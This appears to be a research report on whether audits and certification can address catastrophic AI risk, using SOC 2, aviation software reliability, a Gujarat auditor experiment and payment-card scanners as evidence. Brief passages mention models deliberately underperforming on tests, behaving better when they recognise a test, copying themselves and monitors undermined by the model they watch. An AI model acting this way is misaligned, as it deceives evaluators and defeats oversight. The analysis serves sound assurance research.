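# Can compliance certification deal with catastrophic AI risk?

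## What certification is, and what counts as a catastrophic AI risk

Certification is a written statement by an outside body that an organisation, product or process meets a named standard. Buyers rely on it when they cannot check for themselves. An accountant who stores clients' tax returns with a software company cannot inspect that company's servers, but can ask for a certificate from someone who has. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, typically disclose their security certifications on public "trust center" pages (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*).

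Security auditors mostly look for familiar problems, such as a former employee's account that still works or a backup that nobody has tried to restore. Whether the same methods can deal with AI failures that are rare, new and potentially catastrophic depends first on what an auditor does.

### The chain of assurance

Mango Practice sells software that nearly 2,000 firms, mostly accountants, use to bill clients, track deadlines and exchange documents. Its *Type 2 SOC 2* (2026), an outside accountant's report on the company's security, is a useful example because it is ordinary.

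The chain starts with a standard. For Mango, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) wrote the criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. No later step will add what the writers leave out. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the safety of the cord but not the heating element, a pot can pass every test and still be dangerous.

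Next the company sets the scope, meaning the part of the organisation and the systems that the audit will cover. Mango's management chose one of the five categories, security. It also wrote the description of the system, listed its own controls (the rules, checks and technical barriers meant to reduce a risk) and identified the risks those controls should address. Mango's software runs on Amazon's and Google's computers, but the auditor did not examine either company. This is a normal choice, since management may include such suppliers in the description or leave them out, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022).

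The company then hires and pays an auditor. ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2015), also known as ISO/IEC 17021-1, sets the rules for bodies that certify management systems. It acknowledges that the certifier's income comes from the client and that this is "a potential threat to impartiality".

The auditor collects evidence by reading policies, checking records and testing whether controls worked. Auditors sample because they cannot look at everything, so ISO notes that an audit does not guarantee full conformity. Mango's auditor covered the twelve months to 30 November 2025. The opinion, signed on 26 January 2026, was that "in all material respects" the description was fair and the controls were suitably designed and had operated effectively. The opinion also lists limits: people make mistakes and get around controls, and a control that worked last year may stop working when conditions change.

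Customers, business partners and regulators now rely on the result. The auditor restricted the report to readers who understand the service, the risks and the limits of internal control, but Mango has posted it publicly online. How much readers learn from it varies considerably. *Beyond the Checkbox*, a guide from the audit firm KPMG, advises buyers to examine the scope, the rigour of the testing and the findings closely.

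Accreditation bodies assess whether certifying bodies are competent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes many of the standards but does not certify anyone. Since 1 January 2026, the international authority on accreditation has been a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation, according to *Global ACI*, a notice from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). *What is certification?* (2021), published by its predecessor, IAF, explains that accreditation is voluntary in most countries, so a certifier can operate legally without it. Mango's auditor answers to a different authority, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to AICPA's *System and Organization Controls*, the institute issues the professional standards, can act against members who breach them or skip peer review, and refers unlicensed practitioners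 to state boards. It is currently looking into anonymous allegations about a vendor of compliance services.

### Certificates, attestations and tests

The Mango report is an attestation, meaning an accountant's signed opinion on a company's own description of its controls. It is not a certificate, though salespeople often speak of "SOC 2 certification". (ISO uses "attestation" more broadly, for any statement that something meets requirements.) TechTarget's *SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2)* explains that for a Type I report, the auditor judges how well the company has designed and implemented its controls at one point in time. For a Type II report, which Mango bought, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated over a period. Type II is much stronger evidence, since a company can write an excellent rule and then ignore it.

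If Mango wanted a certificate for its security, it would probably go for ISO/IEC 27001, a management-system standard. Such a standard covers how an organisation sets policy, assesses risks, acts on them and reviews the outcome. According to ISO, certification demonstrates that the management system conforms to the requirements, has been put into effect, and can consistently achieve the organisation's "stated policy and objectives", which the organisation sets itself. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) criticises audits against ISO/IEC 42001 for establishing whether management processes exist without addressing what the staff understand.

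Product certification would apply to the software itself. A certifying body would evaluate a version of Mango's file-sharing tool against requirements for such tools and certify that version. Many certification schemes for physical goods continue after the sale. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the US Federal Communications Commission requires the private bodies that certify radio transmitters to obtain samples from suppliers or the market and recheck them.

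Testing also differs from certification. If Mango paid specialists to attack its file-sharing tool, they would report any flaws they found, such as a way to read other people's documents, but not whether Mango conformed to a standard. A certifier may use test results as evidence, but many audits involve little testing of this kind. Mango could hold a clean SOC 2 report and still have a software flaw that exposes tax returns, provided that its stated controls were sensible and its staff followed them. The nearest equivalent in AI is the pre-release testing of models by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) credit the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

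### Catastrophic AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an AI system causes or enables harm on a very large scale, through misuse or through its own behaviour. A leaked customer list falls outside that definition. Developers describe these risks in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) and found much the same concerns in each. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, groups the risks in a similar way.

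The first area is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a model could give substantial help to someone who wants such a weapon but lacks the expertise. The second is cyberattack, where a model finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems more skilfully or quickly than the attacker could without it. The third is autonomous behaviour, where a system copies itself to other machines, carries out AI research with little human direction, or takes harmful actions that nobody requested. Some companies draw the boundary differently. A later edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* singles out the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere for their emphasis on domain-specific risks.

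Developers have already had to act on these categories. Gomez and colleagues report that recent models crossed capability thresholds for CBRN weapons, which triggered stronger protections under the companies' own frameworks.

Such failures are hard to audit partly because they are rare. Data breaches are common, so the people who write security criteria have a long record of which controls fail and how. There is no comparable record for catastrophic AI failures. Insurers, who rely on such records, have in some cases excluded AI harms from coverage altogether. Brundage and colleagues attribute this to the risks being novel, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised. They also observe that in many industries serious outside scrutiny began only after a major disaster. Repeating that pattern with AI would be dangerous if the first disaster were very large.

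Lack of precedent causes a separate problem. An audit checks something against requirements, and under ISO's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the standard vocabulary for the field, the auditor must have those requirements before the audit begins. This keeps audits fair and repeatable, but it also means that no requirement covers a hazard nobody has thought of, unless the standard obliges the company to look for new hazards. The Frontier Model Forum describes frontier AI systems as changing quickly and perhaps eventually exceeding human understanding in key domains, so the list of known hazards is unlikely to stay complete. Auditors also can't always take test results at face value. Brundage and colleagues expect more capable systems to be more likely to perform below their real ability on purpose.

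Timing also matters, because Mango's software can hurt customers only once they use it, while an AI model can do harm before its release. A thief may steal it, an employee may misuse it, or it may act harmfully while the company is running it internally. Gomez and colleagues find that current outside assurance mostly misses this period. They also cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days. Mango's audit covers twelve months of evidence, and the auditor signs the opinion eight weeks later. On that schedule, a developer would make nearly four major releases between the start of the audited period and the auditor's opinion.

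### Four questions for any assurance regime

These difficulties suggest four questions to ask about a certificate, an audit rule or a testing programme. Does it specify the hazard? Can its method detect that hazard? Is the auditor competent and independent? Does a bad finding stop anything? A regime that does well on most of these questions may still fail because of one weak answer.

The coffee pot with the untested heating element fails the first condition. A regime can meet this condition either by naming the harm or by requiring the company to search for harms of that kind, though the second approach depends heavily on the company's imagination and candour.

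An auditor can confirm from sampled records that staff followed a procedure for reviewing a model, but not whether the model would help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous. Testing for that requires someone with the relevant knowledge and enough access to the model to draw the capability out.

ISO's rulebook is fairly thorough about independence. Besides the client's money, it covers auditors who review their own earlier work, have grown too trusting, or fear that the client will replace them. Brundage and colleagues want to go further, with compulsory disclosure of financial ties, cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. Competence may be harder to ensure than independence. An experienced security auditor could easily assess Mango, but specialists who can judge a frontier model are scarce, according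 to Gomez and colleagues.

A certifying body can refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate, but the client's product stays on sale unless a law, a contract or a worried customer prevents it. Carnahan and Phelps describe a stronger arrangement for children's products in the United States, where the regulator requires independent testing and backs it with penalties, import checks and recalls. In Gomez and colleagues' analysis of possible audits of AI developers, those that examine the model itself can directly delay a release, while those that examine governance add procedures and reports but do not directly constrain the technology.

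### Discipline or comfort

People who favor management-system audits argue that a disciplined process can find risks that no list names. A company that regularly asks what could go wrong, makes someone responsible for the answer and checks whether the remedy worked should notice a new danger sooner than one that checks only for known dangers. Gomez and colleagues make a version of this case for AI. They recommend risk-based auditing, in which the auditor sets priorities from the organisation's own risk profile rather than a fixed rotation of departments. They concede that examining models gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but argue that this evidence goes out of date quickly as models and methods of attack change. Oversight boards, escalation routes and release decisions change more slowly, so audits of governance offer "broader and more durable coverage". They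 add that weak access controls and poor oversight can make a catastrophe more likely, and that tests of a model will not reveal these problems.

Critics reply that certification reliably produces comfort but may not reduce the danger. They can point to ISO, which defines the value of certification as "the degree of public confidence and trust" that a competent and impartial assessment establishes. That confidence is worth having only if the danger has fallen too. Otherwise the certificate makes matters worse, because people who feel reassured stop looking for problems. Some of the sharpest warnings come from people who want more auditing. Brundage and colleagues fear that audits of AI companies could turn into "a checkbox exercise". They call for continually updated assessments in place of "stale PDFs", since a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. KPMG, which sells SOC 2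 examinations, cautions that automated compliance tools may confirm that a control exists without addressing whether it works.

Both camps agree that a company can document a risk process and have it audited. They disagree about whether its staff then use the process to look for dangers the auditor never asked about, or spend the time preparing for the next audit.

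## What a passed audit can prove about rare and new failures

Suppose a developer tests an AI model 10,000 times and nothing goes wrong. Even if the staff are honest, the auditor is competent and the procedure is sound, some danger could remain, and a short calculation shows how much.

### What 10,000 clean tests leave open

Let p be the chance that the model fails in any single use. It then has a 1 − p chance of getting through one test, and a (1 − p)^n chance of getting through n tests in a row, provided that the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use. To find how high p could plausibly be, statisticians look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

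(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is nearly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests, is about 3/n.

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate that high. If people use the model a million times a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. To show with the same confidence that the model fails no more than once a day, the developer would need 3 million tests without a failure. For no more than one failure in ten years, it would need about 11 billion. Three hundred bad recipes a day would be a nuisance, but even one failure in ten years is far too many if it could kill thousands of people.

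The tests need to be both independent and representative. Ten thousand rewordings of the same 50 questions are closer to 50 independent tests than to 10,000, and 50 tests without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. Making the tests representative is even harder, because nobody knows what users will ask next year or which tools they will connect to the model.

Ordinary audits use much smaller samples. If an auditor picks 30 staff accounts at random from a large company and finds no faults, nearly one in ten of the company's accounts could still be faulty. That may be good enough for account management, since a company can usually survive a few stale accounts.

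### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

Aircraft engineers met this problem when they began to use software to control flight. The requirement they most often quoted was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met this standard would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

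In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate such a figure. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, which would run for about 10 billion hours on average before its first failure. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and test budgets for such systems rarely cover more than ten copies.

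Butler and Finelli reject two shortcuts. The first is to remove bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment they reanalysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as programmers removed the first six bugs. If that trend had continued perfectly, the program would have met the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini also saw diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system, where increasing testing nearly 12-fold increased the average running time between failures less than fourfold. Programmers find and fix the frequent faults early, so the remaining faults are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

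The other shortcut is redundancy, where three teams write separate versions of a program and the aircraft follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the majority will be wrong about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

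Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 months of testing would be enough. Computers have since become much cheaper, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now simulate very long test runs. They also deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence. As the runs grow longer, though, more of the doubt is about the test equipment, including whatever decides that an answer was correct. A developer that uses one AI model to grade another can run 10 million tests instead of 10,000, but the extra tests won't reveal a kind of dangerous answer that the grader misses.

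Regulators had to certify aircraft anyway. The aviation software guidelines of the time called for good engineering practice and documentation, but set no numerical requirement for software errors. Littlewood and Strigini summarised the situation by saying that since nobody could prove the required reliability, "some other, insufficient method of certification will be adopted", though they later acknowledged that some readers thought this a caricature. There is a similar tension in IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic control systems. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard's writers highly recommend statistical testing for the most critical software in one part, but recognise in another that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

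Management-system standards also certify the process instead of the product. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much a process's record of success can prove. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and we knew nothing about it beforehand, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A developer with ten safe releases would have an 11 in 12 chance that the next one is safe, and a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The formula assumes that the eleventh model resembles the first ten.

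### How jetliners became safe anyway

The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex machine can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models never reproduce the world exactly. Yet passenger jets are extremely safe. The US aviation regulator requires each safety-critical system to average more than a billion flight hours between failures, and decades of flying have broadly confirmed its assessments.

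Downer's explanation in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017) is that regulators do not really depend on the tests. They look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the new one differs only slightly, and expect about the same reliability. This requires extensive service experience and designs that hardly change. Reaching extreme reliability also requires an industry that investigates and corrects its failures.

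Aviation became safer only after many fatal crashes and decades of caution about new technology. Downer's *Book Review* (2017) of a study of near misses in aviation reports 51 fatal commercial crashes in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. Manufacturers later waited until air forces had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before adopting them, even though both would save fuel.

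Concorde shows how an accident-free record can mislead when a design is not stable. It had new wings, new alloys, unusual landing gear and a movable nose. It had no serious accident in its first 24 years of service, and many people remember it as a very safe aircraft. But only 14 entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights, against about 232 million by the Boeing 737 over the same period. Even if none of Concorde's flights had crashed, the 3/n rule would have allowed a crash rate as high as 6 in 100,000 flights. Its single crash, in July 2000, made it at least ten times less reliable than conventional jets.

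Frontier AI is used heavily, but its design changes too often for that use to build up a long record of any one model. A model that people use a million times a day would need nearly eight months to reach the 737's 232 million. With a major release every 110 days or so, the developer would have replaced it twice by then. Brundage and colleagues add that the surrounding software and the behaviour of users keep changing too. Developers release new models largely because they can do things the old ones could not, and the old model's record does not cover those new abilities, even if the engineering changes are as modest as those between one Boeing and the next.

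AI companies can only partly rely on learning from failure. They study small incidents, but aviation engineers learned much of what they know from crashes that killed everyone on board and left the rest of the world intact. Nobody would accept a comparable series of AI catastrophes in order to improve engineering.

Downer also argues in *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the practices that made flying safe "could never be wholly legislated, audited, and enforced by third parties". A regulator can insist on more scrutiny for new designs than for light modifications, but someone at the company has to decide what counts as light, often with a lot of money at stake. Downer still considers rigorous oversight vital. He thinks rules and inspections ought to catch errors like the missing bolts that apparently caused a Boeing 737 MAX 9 to lose a panel in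 flight in January 2024.

### How far a pass should move a reader

An audit is rarely a long series of identical trials, so the 3/n rule seldom applies to it directly, but Bayes' rule does. Under Bayes' rule, how much a piece of evidence should change a belief depends on how much more often that evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false.

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 AI systems are dangerous, and auditors pass 98% of the safe systems and 90% of the dangerous ones. Then 97,020 safe systems and 900 dangerous ones pass, so about 0.92% of the certified systems are dangerous. A passed audit should therefore lower a customer's estimate of the chance that a system is dangerous from 1% to about 0.92%.

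These figures are invented, but they show why certification can look more successful than it is. The certifying body could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of certified systems are safe, but 99% of all the systems were safe before the audit. Failing the audit would be more informative than passing it, because 100 dangerous systems and 1,980 safe ones fail, which means nearly 5% of the systems that fail are dangerous.

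The audit is weak because 90% of dangerous systems pass it. If auditors caught 90% of them instead, a pass would lower the risk from 1% to about 0.1%. If auditors never check for the hazard, dangerous and safe systems pass at the same rate, so the risk after a pass is still 1%.

That last result has one exception. Careful companies may be both more likely to pass an audit and less likely to build something dangerous. If so, passing even an audit of password management would be weak evidence that the company's AI model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on whether certified companies really are more careful, which we can't determine by calculation.

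Each repeat of the audit helps only a little. At the pass rates in the example, it would take about 27 passes in a row to cut the risk to a tenth, and that assumes each audit is independent of the others. An auditor who returns every year with the same questions will probably miss the same things, just as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same inputs.

Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded that someone who knows nothing about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To be confident after that test that the program will run for a million hours, an observer would essentially have to have believed it beforehand. Likewise, readers who find a certificate conclusive must have got most of their confidence from something else.

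### Checklists and attackers

If nobody has thought of a hazard, systems that have it will probably pass an audit about as often as safe ones. A fixed checklist can include only failures that have already happened or that somebody has imagined. A more thorough auditor would be more certain about the items on the list but wouldn't learn more about anything else.

Engineers tested the cabin of the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner, under pressure, so they knew about the general hazard. Two Comets were lost in 1953 and 1954, and according to Downer the accidents revealed that the metal was cracking at the corners of the rectangular windows. The pressure tests had missed this because they did not quite reproduce the conditions of flight. Airliners have had oval windows ever since, but an inspector would have had no reason to check the shape of the windows until the accidents showed that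 it mattered.

In many branches of engineering, a generous safety margin covers some of what the designers failed to foresee. A bridge that can hold three times the expected load, for example, will survive quite a few unforeseen events. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this seldom works for software, which tends to fail from a particular combination of events that nobody noticed, rather than from too much of some identifiable stress. It is hard to add a safety margin against a combination that nobody has thought of.

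AI makes it harder to list what could go wrong. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that existing AI risk standards mainly address narrow systems, which do one kind of task, and that the science is too unsettled for a stable consensus. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and what they connect it to. Most organisations do not systematically list the ways someone could misuse their systems.

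Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems as a criminal would. These testers start instead with a goal, such as reading another client's tax return, and try any route that might lead there. The company has to specify the harm but not how it could happen, so the testers can find a flaw that nobody has listed. Testers of AI models can likewise try to get dangerous help from a model in any way they can.

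A very low failure rate in representative tests is also weak evidence that a model is safe from deliberate misuse. If one input in a billion makes a model give dangerous instructions, ordinary users will almost never come across it, but an attacker will search for it and, after finding it, may be able to use it every time. Auditors may learn more about this danger from a day with a skilled attacker than from another million random trials.

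If the testers' attacks reveal no danger, however, one may still exist. The 3/n rule no longer applies, because the testers chose their attempts deliberately instead of sampling them from normal use, but Bayes' rule does. If the testers would find a real danger 70% of the time and never raise a false alarm, an unsuccessful search lowers the probability of a danger from 1% to about 0.3%. That is much lower than 0.92%, but nobody knows whether 70% is the right figure. Planting flaws and counting how many the testers find would test it only for flaws that somebody had already imagined. A criminal may also have more time than the testers had, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

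Auditors can partly replace checklists with a search for hazards. Brundage and colleagues want them to define their own measures and criteria, instead of confirming the ones a company has chosen, and to adjust the audit's scope as problems emerge. That should help with hazards that the company has overlooked or would prefer not to discuss, but not with hazards that the auditors haven't thought of either.

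### Safeguards that do not depend on foresight

People who defend management-system audits can accept this arithmetic and still argue that it describes a bad audit. If the standard requires a company to keep looking for new hazards, the company can promptly add a danger to its risk register even if nobody had heard of it when the standard was published. The standard can also require the company to hire people to attack its systems, and the auditor would then check that this search was done.

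Some controls work even if nobody foresees the failure. An AI system with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, whether because of a bug, a malicious user or behaviour that no one predicted. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around a computer so that nobody has to rely on the computer too heavily. They cite guidelines for British nuclear power stations, under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms had to provide any further reliability the station needed.

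Testing each barrier separately makes the number of trials practical. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a barrier fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, which is tedious but possible. If two such barriers are independent, they would fail together at most once in 100 million demands. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300 million trials.

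But barriers can fail together, as the three versions of the flight software could. If one administrator can switch off both barriers, or if the monitoring system relies on the AI model it is supposed to monitor, the second barrier may add very little. A company also can't count on testing to expose the connection. Butler and Finelli give the example of two program versions that fail together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times more often than if their failures were independent. Engineers could run both versions for 100 years and most likely never see them fail together. An auditor is more likely to find a shared weakness by asking what the barriers have in common.

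Incident reporting also works without foresight, although only after something has gone wrong. Staff can report that something odd has happened without being able to explain it, and a company that investigates the report can add the hazard to its list before a larger version occurs. Brundage and colleagues would have a serious incident trigger a new review, and would withdraw an audit's conclusions automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. This should work well for dangers that give some warning, but it helps much less with a failure that is catastrophic the first time or that nobody notices.

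The defenders are right that a management system can reduce the risk of failures that nobody has imagined. But it is hard for an auditor to tell a good search for new hazards from a poor one, since the minutes of a meeting do not show whether anyone had a useful idea. There is also little research to guide the auditor. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that users of IEC 61508 still could not agree how reliable a system was likely to be if its makers had followed the recommended practices. They warned the profession against falling back on "compliance-based schemes", which give people little reason to learn what works. An auditor could at least ask for evidence that the company is learning, such as the new hazards it found last year and what it changed as a result.

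## Experiments on auditors, scanners and security standards

The calculations so far assume that auditors are honest, their tools work and the standard covers the right things. Researchers have tested these assumptions by establishing the facts independently and comparing them with the audit results. They studied factories and computer security rather than AI models, but their experiments show how an audit can fail even when everyone knows what the hazard is.

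### Auditors who misreport

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler chimney, and sent the results to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

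*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000 rupees, but plants reported paying about 24,000 on average, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use and gave them only a cursory look. Factory owners went to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow them up, but they lost.

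The researchers worked with the regulator on an experiment covering 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half the plants for a reformed system and left the rest under the old one. In the reformed system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, who received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

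Near the end of the experiment, the engineers remeasured a sample of plants in both groups. Under the old system, 55.7% of their readings were within the legal limit, but the auditors' figure was 28.8 percentage points higher. The reform reduced that gap by 23.4 points, leaving about 5 points of false "compliant" readings.

The old system's reports on soot and other airborne particles were especially suspicious. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit, and placed 73% of them just below it, between 75% and 100% of the permitted amount. The engineers found that 59% were over the limit, so plants cleaning up just enough to comply could not explain the auditors' readings.

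Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the reformed rules. This suggests that the incentives changed the reports, rather than the reform attracting more honest auditors. Comparing these firms' reports directly with the engineers' measurements gives less certain evidence, because there were fewer measurements.

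About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.211 standard deviations lower under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they believe those readings were genuine.

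The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily have been chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator rarely punished small violations severely. When its own inspectors found pollution slightly over the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the power less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit. More honest audits seem to have changed factories' behavior mainly where a bad result was likely to be punished.

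The experiment can't show which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced the changes together. The accuracy bonus probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported rose sharply when the bonus began. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the engineers might have started colluding with the auditors they were checking.

### Tools that miss

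An auditor can also be wrong without lying. Businesses that take card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), maintained by a council that the card companies founded. Most online shops can fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pay for a quarterly remote scan of their website instead of having an on-site audit. The scanning company certifies the sites that pass.

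*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2019) tested how much these scans detect, using an online shop built with 35 deliberate flaws. A remote scanner could in principle detect 29 of them, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. The researchers ordered scans from six companies, four of which the council had approved. After each scan they fixed only what the company told them to fix, then ordered another, until the shop passed.

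| Price of the service | Approved by the council | Flaws found, out of 29 | Flaws left when the shop passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| $2,995 a year and $495 a year (two companies, same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |
| $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |

Even the best scanner passed the shop with seven flaws still in place. Price was a poor guide to quality. The most expensive service used the same system as one that cost a sixth as much, and it left more flaws than the $250 service.

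None of the payment-card scanners detected that the shop accepted logins without encryption, or that an attacker could break in by typing database commands into either of two login forms, although each scanner sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Flaws of this kind are hard for any scanner to detect from outside. When the researchers also ran four general-purpose website scanners, one detected the unencrypted logins and another found one of the two faulty forms, but the two commercial products found neither of these flaws.

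Other flaws remained because scanners found them and passed the shop anyway. All six scanners reported that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, but only two demanded a fix, even though the council's guidelines treat this flaw as an automatic failure. At least five of the six companies broke the guidelines by disregarding problems they had detected. Rahaman and colleagues did not investigate why, but they point out that a strict scanning company may lose customers frustrated at failing. Gujarat's auditors had a similar reason to be lenient.

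The researchers then ran 17 harmless checks on 1,203 live websites that took card payments, and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have stopped them from passing a compliance scan. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because most of the sites did not advertise whether they were compliant, so the researchers had to assume they had passed a scan. About half of the failing sites had only one such flaw. The most common flaw by far, on 63% of all the sites, was loading scripts from elsewhere without checking them for tampering. Criminals can use this to steal card details, but it takes more work than exploiting an exposed database, which 5% of the sites had.

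Even a perfect scanner would leave most of the standard unchecked. The longest version of the questionnaire for shops has 340 questions, and the researchers judged that a scanner could verify the answers to only 31. The bank largely has to trust the shop's answers to the rest, such as whether the shop restricts physical access to card data. Larger merchants have on-site audits, which the researchers did not test.

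The council sent the paper to the companies that run its scanner tests. It told the researchers that it keeps changing those tests so that scanning companies cannot learn them, and that it routinely warns or removes scanners after customers complain.

### Standards with gaps

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) looked for what could still go wrong if the auditor is honest, the tools are perfect and the company obeys every rule. They read three US standards line by line: the Internal Revenue Service's rules for protecting tax records, PCI DSS, and part of the security rules for the electricity grid. At least three researchers examined each standard.

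A study of three security standards found 148 security problems that could exist in an organisation that followed the standards to the letter. It rated the risk as extremely high for three of the problems, high for 25, moderate for 60 and low for 60. There were 81 problems in the tax rules, 46 in the payment-card standard and 21 in the grid rules.

In about two-thirds of cases, the standard was too vague or incomplete for a company to follow it safely. For example, the tax rules required a review after any "significant change" but didn't define the term or specify who should do the review. One of the three most serious problems was in the grid rules, which required operators to manage software updates but not to try them on a test system first. An update of this kind caused a nuclear power plant to shut down in 2008.

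Most of the other problems could lead directly to a data breach. After an attack, the tax rules let technicians restore a system from a backup without checking whether the attacker had already infected the backup. A few rules were worse than having no rule. The tax rules required staff to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down near their desks. The payment-card standard imposed extra audit checks on companies that had certain monitoring tools, so a company could avoid the checks by not having the tools.

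Four practitioners reviewed 49 of the 148 problems, including all three of the most serious. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, called ten plausible and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use these documents as line-by-line checklists, which supports the researchers' decision to read them literally. The findings on the grid rules are less well supported. Their reviewer, who had helped write the wider set of grid standards, confirmed only one of nine. He explained that the researchers had read this standard on its own, although others in the set help protect the same equipment.

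Stevens and colleagues counted gaps in the standards but did not measure how many attacks the standards prevent, so their results do not mean that companies would be safer without them. An organisation can also do more than a standard requires. For instance, New York City's cybersecurity agency had an automatic alert for unknown devices on its network, which dealt with one of the gaps in the tax rules. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) describes other organisations that add their own measures where they think the official requirements fall short. Their customers can't learn about those measures from a certificate of compliance.

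The researchers had trouble finding anyone to take their reports. Over three months they contacted the Internal Revenue Service nine times and received only automatic replies. About half of the problems in the agency's rules were in a section copied from older guidelines by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had since updated them twice. The payment-card council responded by changing one rule in the draft of its next version, so that the standard would cover a company's whole network and not just the part that holds card data. It also considered other changes. The grid expert promised to raise the findings when the standard next came up for revision, which was years away. The organisations that keep public lists of software flaws declined to list these problems because a standard is not software.

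### What five basic controls can stop

The strongest experimental evidence for a short checklist concerns Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme suited to small organisations. Its five controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on access, malware protection and prompt software updates.

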